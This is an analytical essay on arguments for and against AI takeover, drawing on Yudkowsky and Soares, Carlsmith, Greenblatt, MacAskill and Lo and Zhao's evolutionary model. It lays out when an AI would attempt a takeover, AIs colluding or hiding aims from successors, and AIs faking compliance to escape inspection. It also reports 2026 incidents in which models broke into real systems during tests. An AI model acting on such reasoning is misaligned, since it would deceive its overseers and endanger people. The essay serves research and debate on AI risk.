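Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will have a huge mix of preferences, and that at least one of them will probably be open-ended, meaning the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. The step from many preferences to at least one open-ended preference is sound. If an AI has 100 preferences and each has an independent 3% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 95%.

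Carlsmith doubts that the AI must have many preferences, since it might care only about some version of the reward it received in training. His more important objection is that wanting more isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. In his framework, the decision depends on four things: how much the AI wants what power would bring ($A$, for ambition), how happy it is with its best peaceful option ($S$, for satisfaction), how bad a failed attempt would be ($F$) and how much it dislikes the necessary actions in themselves ($I$, for inhibition). If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the AI tries when

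$$pA + (1-p)F - I > S, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{S + I - F}{A - F}.$$

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and a peaceful life 60. If the AI has no inhibitions, it tries when its chance of success is above 60%. If it dislikes lying and killing enough to subtract 30 from the value of any attempt, its chance must be above 90%. If it dislikes them enough to subtract 50, it never tries.

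Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a takeover attempt as having almost no downside for the AI. When $p$ is close to 1 and $I$ is close to zero, an $A$ slightly above $S$ is enough to make the AI favor a takeover, and one open-ended preference among thousands provides such an $A$. That might be true of a vastly superhuman AI, but it is much less plausible for earlier AIs, which would run a real risk of getting caught.

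The inequality does not measure how far the AI's values are from human ones. Carlsmith points out that the standard argument predicts a takeover even by an AI whose long-term values are perfect, because it could also do more good with more power. On this view, ambition and opportunity cause the takeover, and the error in the AI's values only determines what happens afterwards. Reducing the error would therefore not remove the risk of losing control. Limiting the AI's ambition might. Carlsmith sees little commercial reason to build AIs that care about all future galaxies, though companies will want ones that can plan over several years.

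In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill proposed training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. To see how this could discourage a takeover, suppose an AI values a share $r$ of the world's resources at $r/(r + 0.0001)$. It would value a guaranteed 1% at 0.990 and owning everything at 0.9999. If failure is worth nothing to it, it would try to take everything only if its chance of success were above 99%, whereas an AI that valued resources in simple proportion would try at any chance above 1%.

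The book's defenders reply that a cautious AI might find it safer to seize control than to leave people in charge, because those people could build a less cautious rival. They also expect an AI to drop its contracts once it is confident of winning. The example supports this, since the payment stops working when the AI's chance of success passes 99%. Deals could prevent conflict with moderately capable AIs but would give little protection against an AI that couldn't lose.

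### Would it spare people if that were cheap?

An AI that took control wouldn't have to kill anyone. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that people tend to die "as a side effect" when AIs that don't care about them use the world's resources for other ends. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on the subject, agrees that this would happen if the AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive. Their industry might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* also argues that AIs wouldn't keep people for their usefulness, because humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem.

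So the question is whether a tiny amount of concern would be enough. Sparing people would cost very little. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, the Earth catches a fraction

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of what the AIs would eventually own.

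Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 if you ask. This shows that people don't give things away just because they'd hardly miss them. But taking Earth's sunlight is more like robbing a stranger of $77.18, and most rich people wouldn't do that even if they were sure to get away with it. The dispute is over whether an AI would have anything like their scruples.

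*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023) argues that concern for other kinds of mind is a human value like any other, so an AI will have it only if somebody works out how to put it there. Soares's example is that people can wish an ant queen well and hope she gets what she wants, but this doesn't make her wish people well.

Christiano replied in the comments that this was true but left a wrong impression. He argued that humans collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, so it seemed odd to him to be 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Evolution also wasn't aimed at making humans kind to other species, whereas developers train AIs to imitate people and treat them well. And a kindness that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources is too small a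 burden for selection to remove. Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

Soares granted that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way might well give them an enjoyable future, but he objected to the assumption that it would do so in exactly the right way. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how things could go wrong with an AI that cares slightly about people getting what they want. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. It might also keep people around but edit them to suit its other preferences, as humans who love nature might still edit out the parasites.

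One commenter who defended kindness unintentionally showed that a kind agent may still want to change those it cares about. The commenter felt obliged to respect what bacteria are trying to do and wanted them all to survive, but also wanted them to go vegan, which they might not welcome.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. Most people would try something else if the creatures they were helping clearly hated the help, and a kind AI could likewise ask people whether they wanted to be dead or rebuilt. Another commenter pointed out that anyone afraid of helping badly can leave the others alone. These replies seem stronger than the nematode example, because an AI able to rebuild the planet could easily find out what people object to. But the AI would have to care about their answers, and leaving people alone takes effort if factories are replacing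 everything around them.

Comparisons with animals don't settle the matter either. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the book for having no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that remained after they stopped being economically useful are there because some people like them. Monkeys are a more worrying precedent, because many monkey species are losing their forests to farms and roads even though hardly anybody wants them gone.

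Greenblatt puts numbers on all this, and calls them low-effort guesses. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs which took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care a little, or expect a reward from others who care, such as aliens they meet later. A small motive could still fail, if the AIs were impatient or too disorganised to act on minor wishes. All told, he gives about a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, 4% that AIs do so because they actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5% that the fight for control does. That makes about 25% for extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is

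$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 51\%.$$

The argument that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity can fail if the AI is impatient. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year loses about 0.9% of its total value if it waits a month, which is nearly nine million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal.

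A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI that had taken over would care slightly about people at no more than 10–15%, and gave a good reason. Teaching an AI to care about people in a way that lasts as it grows more powerful would take a lot of successful alignment work, and if developers had managed that much, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. If 85% of AIs cared slightly about people, and 5% of those took over compared with 30% of the rest, only about half of the AIs that took over would care. Greenblatt's 85% refers to AIs that have taken over, so the share among AIs in general would have to be higher.

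The debate is more about extinction than loss of control. Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between his estimate and Yudkowsky's should change what anybody does. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity keeps only a billionth of the universe. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty, in which case being spared could be worse than dying.

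### The missing second try

Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't repair a space probe once it has left, and conditions in space are never quite the same as in the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment poses the same problem. In their view, people can study an AI and fix mistakes before it is able to take over, but a mistake after that point is fatal. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on an AI that could take over, and that AI will differ from every AI they were tested on.

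MacAskill, reviewing the book, called this the wrong picture. He said people would first align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on, rather than align a superintelligence with only today's tools. He also thinks the book's comparison with human evolution makes alignment look too hard. Evolution involved no attempt to produce creatures that would pursue reproductive fitness in new environments, whereas developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including some designed to trip it up. They can also adjust it in detail, partly see what is going on inside it, and train it away from a general desire for power.

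The book's defenders reply by comparing AI to a general who might stage a coup. Giving him only one new soldier a day doesn't make him safe, because there will still be a first day on which a coup would succeed. Tests on earlier days are weak evidence of what he will do then. Even if you could read his mind and train him to stop wondering whether he could succeed yet, the training would have to hold in circumstances where you had never tried it. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares consider today's research insufficient, and that critics misread the book as claiming it is irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if every problem appeared early and had an easy solution, only a fool would build a superintelligence that killed everyone.

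Both sides are partly right. If there are ten steps from today's AIs to superintelligence, each with a 2% chance of a fatal failure, the total risk is about 18%. If each step also gives warnings that let people prevent nine failures out of ten, the total falls to about 2%. MacAskill's staircase therefore helps a great deal if the failures are visible and separate. But a single AI that hides its aims, and passes them on to the successors it helps to build, could get through all ten steps without a warning. In that case, safety would depend on preventing that one failure.

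The defenders also doubt that AIs could do the alignment research. They expect weak AIs to be as stumped as people are, or to mislead researchers with confident mistakes, and they expect AIs strong enough to solve the problem to realise that helping isn't in their interest. This assumes no AI is both able to make progress and willing to share it. That might be true, but it is a guess about a wide range of possible systems, and experiments could disprove it long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

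MacAskill replies that if present work is merely insufficient, it is hard to see how anyone can be so sure that more of it, with AI help and extra time, would make no real difference. He has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, depending on how the term is defined, and favours doing many things that each help a little, including creating the option to slow down. The defenders find this reassurance strange. They argue that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that people who think the risk is that high should be demanding that everyone stop.

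### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Carlsmith objects instead that Yudkowsky and Soares show, at most, that an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations. To cause a disaster, the AI would have to seek power in the situations it actually meets where seeking power might work. Carlsmith thinks their book does too little to show that it would.

His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and differs from it in some odd cases. Such an AI isn't honest in the human sense, but it is as safe as an honest AI if schmonesty also rules out the lies that a takeover would require. Similarly, Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched statement would be a lie, but you can still trust both of them with your house keys.

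Refusing to go rogue is an easier task for an AI than bringing about the best possible future. Searching for the best future is like searching for the image that a face detector scores highest, where small flaws in the detector matter a great deal. Checking each action and rejecting those that amount to going rogue is more like using the detector to sort photographs, because the AI needs only an action that passes, not the most obedient one possible. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments, mostly underdeveloped, for the fragility of value, but none for the claim that a slightly wrong rule against seizing power would probably lead to a catastrophe.

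He lists several ways the approach could fail. The AI might find a route to power that its rules don't cover, such as a way to take over without technically lying. Its scruples might be too weak to outweigh a large gain, or so strong that it refuses every job with a trace of risk. It might also have behaved well in training only to avoid correction, in which case its good record wouldn't reveal its motives.

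The first of these problems depends heavily on how many routes to a takeover there are. Suppose an AI's scruples rule out each route with 99% probability, independently of the others. If security measures leave only five workable routes, there is a 95% chance that the scruples rule out all of them. If there are 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%. Imperfect motives and imperfect security can therefore together be enough to prevent a takeover when neither would be enough alone, at least until the AI is so capable that security hardly reduces its options.

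Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's AIs meet such unfamiliar situations only occasionally, whereas a superintelligence would be in them constantly. Carlsmith thinks developers could make the shift to unfamiliar situations smaller by raising an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, then training and testing it at its new level before giving it any real power. The AI would still move from situations where it can't do harm to ones where it can, and a clever AI might be able to tell them apart.

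He himself is hopeful only about AIs of intermediate ability. He thinks that if those AIs follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, people could get a great deal of safety research out of them and use it to find a better way to build their successors.

### Would other AIs stop it?

Having many AIs rather than one offers some protection. Carlsmith suggests that if a few copies of an AI went rogue on some strange input, people could use the rest against them. AIs from different developers, with different flaws, might also expose one another's plots.

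AIs with different flaws could still combine, though, if they agreed on how to divide the future. Suppose five equally strong AIs each value resources in proportion to the amount they get, and people give each of them 1% of the world's resources. If they could take everything and split it evenly, each would get 20%. Joining a plot would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 5% chance of success, assuming that failure brings nothing.

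Distrust is the main obstacle to a plot among AIs. A plotter might warn people beforehand, or turn on the others afterwards to win a bigger share. If each of five plotters has an independent 20% chance of informing on the rest, the plot stays secret 33% of the time, and with 20 plotters only about 1% of the time. People could improve these odds by rewarding informers. But if all 20 are copies of one model, they will probably make the same choice, and the plot stays secret about 80% of the time. A policy of having many different AIs therefore reduces the danger of a plot but increases the danger from natural selection, which also depends on differences among AIs.

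The protection also requires that defenders can keep up with attackers. Some people argue that attack is so much easier than defence that the only stable outcomes are one benevolent AI in charge of everything or enforced limits on AI development. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has defended that view adequately. Supporters of the book scoff at the idea that good AIs will arrive in time to stop bad ones. They say this happens only in stories, where the writer decides the order of events, while real companies release whatever they have and patch the problems later.

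If the checks fail, having many AIs could make things worse for people. Greenblatt notes that with many rogue AIs, one is more likely to benefit from killing a large part of the population on its way to power. Competition also gives an AI more to lose by sparing people. A lone AI would lose almost nothing by delaying a month to spare humanity, whereas if two rivals' industries double in size every month, the one that delays a month ends up half as big as the other. An AI that cared slightly about people could accept the delay if it were alone but might not if it had a rival, unless the two agreed to share the loss.

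### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provided a mild test of some of these claims. In July, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three cases, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall reports that Anthropic first described these cases mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on alignment, saying that the faulty set-ups had made the break-ins possible but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead.

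The incidents fit the first premise well, since the models did things their developers didn't want, in systems that belonged to other people, and training hadn't prevented it. But they fit the other premises poorly, because these models could not have overpowered humanity, the harm stayed within a few organisations' computers, and the companies were able to investigate and publish what had happened and try again.

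That the harm was small tells us little about Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because both sides would have predicted it. The argument is about AIs that can win, and it implies that the failures before that point will be survivable. The break-ins themselves are slightly more informative. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic view a 20% chance, and thinks that such incidents were 90% likely if it is true and 60% likely if it isn't. Their probability should rise to

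$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%.$$

Carlsmith argues that people who treat each scandal as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat long stretches without one as evidence that it is easier than they thought. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more broadly that the book's case rests on stories and analogies, and say that its claims should at least yield testable predictions about near-future AIs.

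People close to the technology drew different conclusions from the incidents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and said the Hugging Face breach helped push him to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, regards the cases so far as generally security incidents, and suggests starting with better security because alignment looks much harder to work on.

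Dinaburg's advice suits systems like these, which people can still contain. It would also help with later systems, since better security leaves an AI fewer routes to power. An AI caught secretly pursuing a long-term goal of its own that made no sense in human terms would be more telling evidence. When Carlsmith wrote his essay, he knew of no especially worrying case. The misbehaving models he had read about were mostly trying to finish a task, be helpful or play some recognisable character, though a few may have pursued power or survival for its own sake. He added that this could change fast.

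## How much misalignment humans could survive

People have come through the AI incidents of 2026 because each failure was small and somebody could repair the damage. It is less clear that people could survive such failures indefinitely if AIs became far more numerous and some were always misaligned with humanity. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao, models that situation mathematically. In the model, humans can survive indefinitely alongside AIs that mostly serve themselves, provided that enough of what the AIs do benefits people.

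### Helping people as insurance

Each individual in the model is an AI instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as copies from one model family, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance takes one of two actions. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on replication and leaves $m$ successors. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health, and leaves $m(1-c)$ successors. "Aligned" here means the action benefits humanity, whatever the AI's goals are. The aligned share, $f$, is the fraction of a lineage's instances that take the aligned action.

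If nothing ever went wrong, lineages that helped people would always become a smaller share of the population. But copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, power failure or shutdown can stop all of them at once. Such a shock happens in each cycle with probability $p$. Each instance then leaves $h_A$ successors through the lineage's own recovery capacity, plus $h_H$ more if humans restore it. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. This targeting accuracy, $s$, is 1/2 if people treat both kinds alike and 1 if they restore only aligned instances. In cycles without a shock, humans can also reward the instances they favour, with the same accuracy, and each rewarded instance leaves $mB$ extra successors.

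Aligned behaviour therefore works like insurance, because it slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but helps it recover after a shock. Suppose a shock happens in one cycle in 50, helping people reduces earnings by 10%, and targeting is perfect. Suppose also that people replace each aligned instance with one successor after a shock, and that the lineage's own capacity is 5% of that. These inputs are invented, and Lo and Zhao don't offer them as estimates. Over 50 cycles with one shock, an entirely self-directed lineage ends up at 5% of the size it would have reached without the shock. An entirely aligned lineage survives the shock intact but grows 10% more slowly in the other 49 cycles, so it reaches only 0.6% of that size. A lineage with an aligned share of 15% reaches 9.5%.

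Over many cycles, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithmic growth. Without rewards in normal cycles, this is

$$p\ln\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\big] + (1-p)\ln\big[m(1-cf)\big], \qquad r = 2s-1.$$

Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 gives the aligned share $f^*$ that maximises growth, with rewards included:

- If $s = 1/2$, then $f^* = 0$, because every lineage gets the same help and only the aligned ones pay for it.
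- If $s > 1/2$ and $rB \ge c$, then $f^* = 1$, because the extra rewards cover the cost of alignment.
- If $s > 1/2$ and $rB < c$, the best lineage is usually a mixture, though $f^*$ can still be 0 or 1.

When there are no rewards, so that $B = 0$, the formula for the mixture is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r},$$

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 counting as 1. The term $p/c$ is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the premium. The middle term is what selfish instances gain when people restore them by mistake. The last one reflects the lineage's ability to recover without people. In the example,

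$$f^* = \frac{0.02}{0.10} - 0 - 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.151,$$

so selection favours an aligned share of about 15%.

### The share that humans need

Whether 15% is enough depends on what AIs do to people. In the model, the human population's logarithmic growth per generation is

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda(\nu)\big[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-\big].$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is the growth rate humans would have without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm of self-directed activity. Exposure, $\Lambda$, measures how much AI matters to human life. It rises with $\nu$, the number of AI instances per human, towards a limit $\Lambda_\infty$, which may be infinite. Setting growth to zero at that limit gives the required share:

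$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

If exposure has no upper limit, the term with $\gamma_H$ disappears. If aligned activity then helps people nine times as much as self-directed activity harms them, the required share of aligned activity is $1/(9+1) = 0.10$, and humans survive in the example where AIs act for themselves 85% of the time. If the two effects are equal, the required share is 0.50, and the same AIs drive humans to extinction.

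A limit on exposure makes survival easier. If $\gamma_H$ is 0.25 (about 28% growth per generation) and both effects are 0.5, a limit of $\Lambda_\infty = 1$ lowers the required share of aligned AIs from 0.50 to 0.25. If $\gamma_H$ were above $\Lambda_\infty\beta_-$, humans would survive even without any aligned AIs.

This result assumes that AIs can outgrow humans without help. The growth rate of a self-directed lineage that receives no human support is

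$$\gamma_A = p\ln h_A + (1-p)\ln m,$$

and the condition is $M\gamma_A > \gamma_H$, where $M$ is the number of AI cycles in a human generation. Lo and Zhao put $M$ at 25 to 120 today. With the example's numbers, 50 cycles per generation and human growth of 28%, an instance would have to leave about 1.07 successors in a normal cycle. If the condition holds, an aligned share above the required one lets both populations grow without limit, while a share below it eventually takes the human population to zero.

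Small changes to the example make a large difference. In this table, each row changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Change to the example | Aligned share | Above a required share of 10%? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Yes | No |
| Targeting accuracy of 95% | 9% | No | No |
| AIs' own recovery capacity is 15% of the human one | 5% | No | No |
| Rewards worth 5% of normal earnings | 35% | Yes | No |
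| Rewards worth 10% of normal earnings | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| A shock in one cycle in ten | 96% | Yes | Yes |

Targeted rewards are the most useful tool here. With perfect targeting, they reduce the effective cost of alignment from $c$ to $c - B$, so the insurance term becomes $p/(c-B)$. The last row has a stranger implication, that engineers who make AI systems more reliable also weaken the AIs' reason to help people.

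People need more accurate targeting to survive than to get some alignment. In the example, selection favours some alignment once people's accuracy is above about 89%, but they need about 96% to get an aligned share of 10%. If AIs can outgrow a society unaided, one with 93% accuracy would be dying out even as it saw AIs do useful things for people in every cycle.

### How alignment erodes

Even a large enough aligned share may not last, because a lineage could spend some of its earnings on its own recovery capacity instead of relying on people for protection. Suppose each unit spent this way buys $\zeta$ units of recovery. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage should buy protection only from the cheaper source, and that it should switch from people to its own recovery at $\zeta = rh_H/c$. With perfect targeting, $h_H = 1$ and a cost of 10%, this threshold is 10. The lineage gives up 2% of its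 earnings to help people when $\zeta$ is below 10, but spends the same 2% on its own recovery and nothing on people when $\zeta$ is above 10. Near the threshold, a slight improvement in backup technology could therefore end alignment abruptly.

Growth in the number of AIs can do the same without any new technology. If a fixed amount of human repair work is spread over more instances, each gets less, and $h_A/h_H$ rises. In the example, the aligned share falls below 10% once the AI population slightly more than doubles, and reaches zero once it slightly more than quadruples. Shocks that shrink the AI population can restore alignment, but not permanently if AIs can grow unaided. This mechanism depends on repair work being scarce. But a software patch can serve a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao drop the scarcity assumption in another part of the paper.

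People may also stop targeting, because checking which AIs deserve help takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits of aligned AIs whether they check or not. If the benefits are entirely shared, people who target have slightly fewer descendants than people who don't, and selection eventually removes the habit. If people who target also get a private benefit, the habit can spread, but only once enough others have it to make AIs behave better. This is the least convincing of the three mechanisms because it treats targeting as a trait that people inherit over generations, when a government could raise taxes and hire inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses depend on institutions.

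But inspectors need skills that don't depend on the AIs. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model humans choosing between relying on AI and keeping skills that work without it. Keeping those skills is a disadvantage in normal times and helps only when AI systems fail, so the more reliable the AI is, the fewer people stay able to supervise it. In one of their examples, people who stay independent have 30% fewer offspring, and AI systems have a 0.2% chance of failing in each cycle. With 50 cycles per generation, selection favours independence in about 32% of people, but controlling the AIs requires 40%.

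### Punishing selfish AIs

Humans could instead punish self-directed AIs by restricting their replication. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under this policy: those that are openly self-directed, those that comply by helping people, those that are self-directed but pay to look aligned, and those that pay to escape and replicate where humans have no control. In their example, complying costs 10% of earnings, looking aligned costs 15% and escaping costs 20%, and inspectors misjudge one AI in ten.

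If the penalty removes less than about 12% of an AI's successors, open selfishness does best. Above about 56%, faking compliance does best, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake and never catch the fakers. Real compliance does best only between these limits. Regulators who respond to every scandal with a harsher penalty could therefore end up with a population of AIs that pass inspection but don't help anyone.

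After control ends, selection depends on the remaining incentives. If people treat all AIs alike, aligned lineages lose ground in every normal cycle. If people keep targeting their help, the change can be very slow. In three simulated cases, the aligned share was heading for between 20% and 48%, but it still averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, so people could easily mistake the early years for success. The population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years, to get close to its final level.

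### A race that luck can decide

The calculations so far either hold human repair capacity per AI instance fixed or let it fall as the number of AIs grows. Lo and Zhao also let this capacity grow with the human population. More people can then restore more AIs, which makes alignment more valuable to AIs. That helps the human population grow further. If the population shrinks, the same loop can shrink it further.

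A simulation of this loop used a required aligned share of 32% and AIs that could recover on their own. To reach that share, human repair capacity had to grow to nearly six times the AIs' own capacity. It started below that threshold, but AIs were still rare enough that the human population grew anyway. The outcome depended on whether humans reached the threshold before AIs became numerous enough to reverse that growth. In one run, five shocks held the AIs back in the first human generation, and humans crossed the threshold in the fourth. In another, there was only one early shock, AIs multiplied too fast, and humans declined towards zero. Across 1,000 runs that differed only in the timing of shocks, humans reached the threshold in time in 52%, within ten generations.

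In the model, AIs that can't recover on their own can't drive humans extinct, even when the aligned share is below the required level. As humans decline, they restore fewer AIs, so each shock does the AIs more damage. The AI population collapses, and humans recover. Lo and Zhao simulated a case where the aligned share was 20% and the required share was 32%, and the two populations rose and fell in turn. Humans can therefore survive more misalignment if they keep AIs dependent on them.

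### What the model leaves out

The results depend on inputs that nobody knows how to measure. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible-looking ranges. The aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of them without rewards, and in 36.4% with rewards worth 20% of earnings. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities of survival. The draws also assume AIs that can't recover alone, which are the AIs that can't drive humans to extinction.

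A more serious problem is the assumption that instances in a lineage choose their actions independently, which allows a lineage to be 15% aligned. Copies of one model tend to behave alike. If they all act together, a lineage can no longer spread its risks, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the example's numbers, alignment then disappears once the AIs' own recovery capacity is above about 0.6% of humans' capacity, instead of about 20%. The 15% aligned lineage would be replaced by an entirely selfish one.

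Lo and Zhao also assume that AIs reach the favoured share immediately, although in their own simulations this can take centuries. They specify AI's effects on human population growth directly rather than deriving them from an economic model. Their AIs also don't plan. An AI that could foresee the next shock, or persuade the people who decide what to restore, might do better than any lineage in the model.

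### Cells that stop cooperating

Animals live with constant misalignment among their own cells. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, and selection favours any that divide when they shouldn't, but most people don't die of cancer.

The body relies on many imperfect defences against cancer. Cells repair their DNA, and badly damaged cells usually kill themselves. Immune cells destroy some of the abnormal ones that remain. The skin and gut constantly shed their outer cells, which take with them most of the mutations that arise there. If a dangerous lineage had to get past five independent defences that each stopped 90% of such lineages, only one in 100,000 would succeed. Large animals seem to need better defences. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people but don't appear to die of cancer more often. They carry about 20 copies of the gene TP53, which makes damaged cells stop dividing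 or die, while people have one in each set of chromosomes.

This is good evidence that a complex system can survive misalignment that never goes away. But the defences evolved over hundreds of millions of years, as animals with worse ones died young and others survived to breed. Humanity's defences against AI haven't been through a similar process of selection among civilisations.

Cancer also shows that a thing can destroy what it depends on. A tumour dies with its host, yet tumours kill millions of people a year. In Lo and Zhao's model, the AIs shrink as their human supporters decline, which eases the pressure on humans, whereas a tumour can keep growing as the patient weakens. A few cancers even spread from one animal to another and so outlive their first host. One is a facial tumour that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting, which has killed most of the devils in the areas it has reached.

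### Employees who serve themselves

Firms are a closer comparison, because employees and managers can plan. A manager who likes a large office and a quiet life is slightly misaligned with the shareholders. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called the resulting losses agency costs. TheoryHub's *Agency Costs* defines them as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what agents spend on reassuring the owners, and whatever loss remains. Companies prosper even though nobody expects these costs to be zero.

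Fraud is an extreme case of misalignment. Examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to it every year, according to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*. Across 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, a typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. The median loss was $104,000 but the average was $1,457,000, so a few large frauds caused most of the losses. In 1995, Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, collapsed because of losses that a single trader had hidden. Other banks carried on, but if misaligned AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to carry on.

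The economist Robin Hanson thinks economists' research on hired agents should reassure people about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to Christiano's scenario, in which AIs gradually take over because people train them to hit measurable targets. Hanson argues that losses to agents should grow roughly in proportion to the value the agents create, so people could lose more and still be better off. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they still predict modest losses. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old who has to hire people to manage a fortune, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer managers.

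*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a post co-written with Tom Davidson, explains why this reassurance is weak. Most of the models assume that the employer knows every action open to the agent and that courts can enforce the contract. A search found only two papers in which the employer was less capable of reasoning than the agent. Hanson's child is safe partly because adults run the courts and the police. The post does make one good point in his favour, that people would soon stop using AIs they couldn't hold to agreements, but this protects people only while they can still stop.

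The post also reports that Christiano never predicted enormous agency costs. The worry is that AIs could take a modest share of wealth and accumulate it. As a rough calculation, suppose all wealth earns 10% a year, and AIs take 1% of human wealth each year and reinvest everything. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 35 years if people spend 5% of their wealth each year, or after about 76 years if people spend nothing. A dishonest employee eventually spends the money, retires or dies, but an AI lineage needn't do any of these. The calculation assumes that AIs can own what they take and that nobody recovers it through taxes.

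### Small misalignments that add up

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose control without a sudden takeover or any AI seeking power. They focus on whether economies, cultures and states are aligned with what people want. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but they think the main reason is that the systems depend on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AIs did that work better and more cheaply, the systems would no longer depend on people and could stop serving their interests.

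In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages disappeared, most people would lose their means of influencing what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and a worse one in which AIs outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

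States might change in a similar way. Governments funded mainly by oil tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less, and the same could happen to a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits even dictators, but automated forces might not refuse. Cultural ideas that ruined their communities have tended to die out with them, but that limit would disappear if AIs could spread ideas among themselves.

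Kulveit and colleagues think that when one part of society corrects another, the problem can merely move. For example, a government could replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but citizens would then depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies that profit from automation would also have more money to lobby against limits on it. All this could happen while "each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". By Lo and Zhao's measure, such AIs might even count as aligned, since they could be providing people with excellent services.

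A count of the human population also wouldn't show whether people had lost their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Elections might continue while voters' choices made little difference.

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping humans from gradually losing power to AI. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AIs make, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They admit that limits on AI would sacrifice economic value, so countries that adopted them could fall behind countries that didn't. This is the competitive pressure Hendrycks describes, but here it weeds out human involvement rather than careful AIs.

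### Would everyone lose control?

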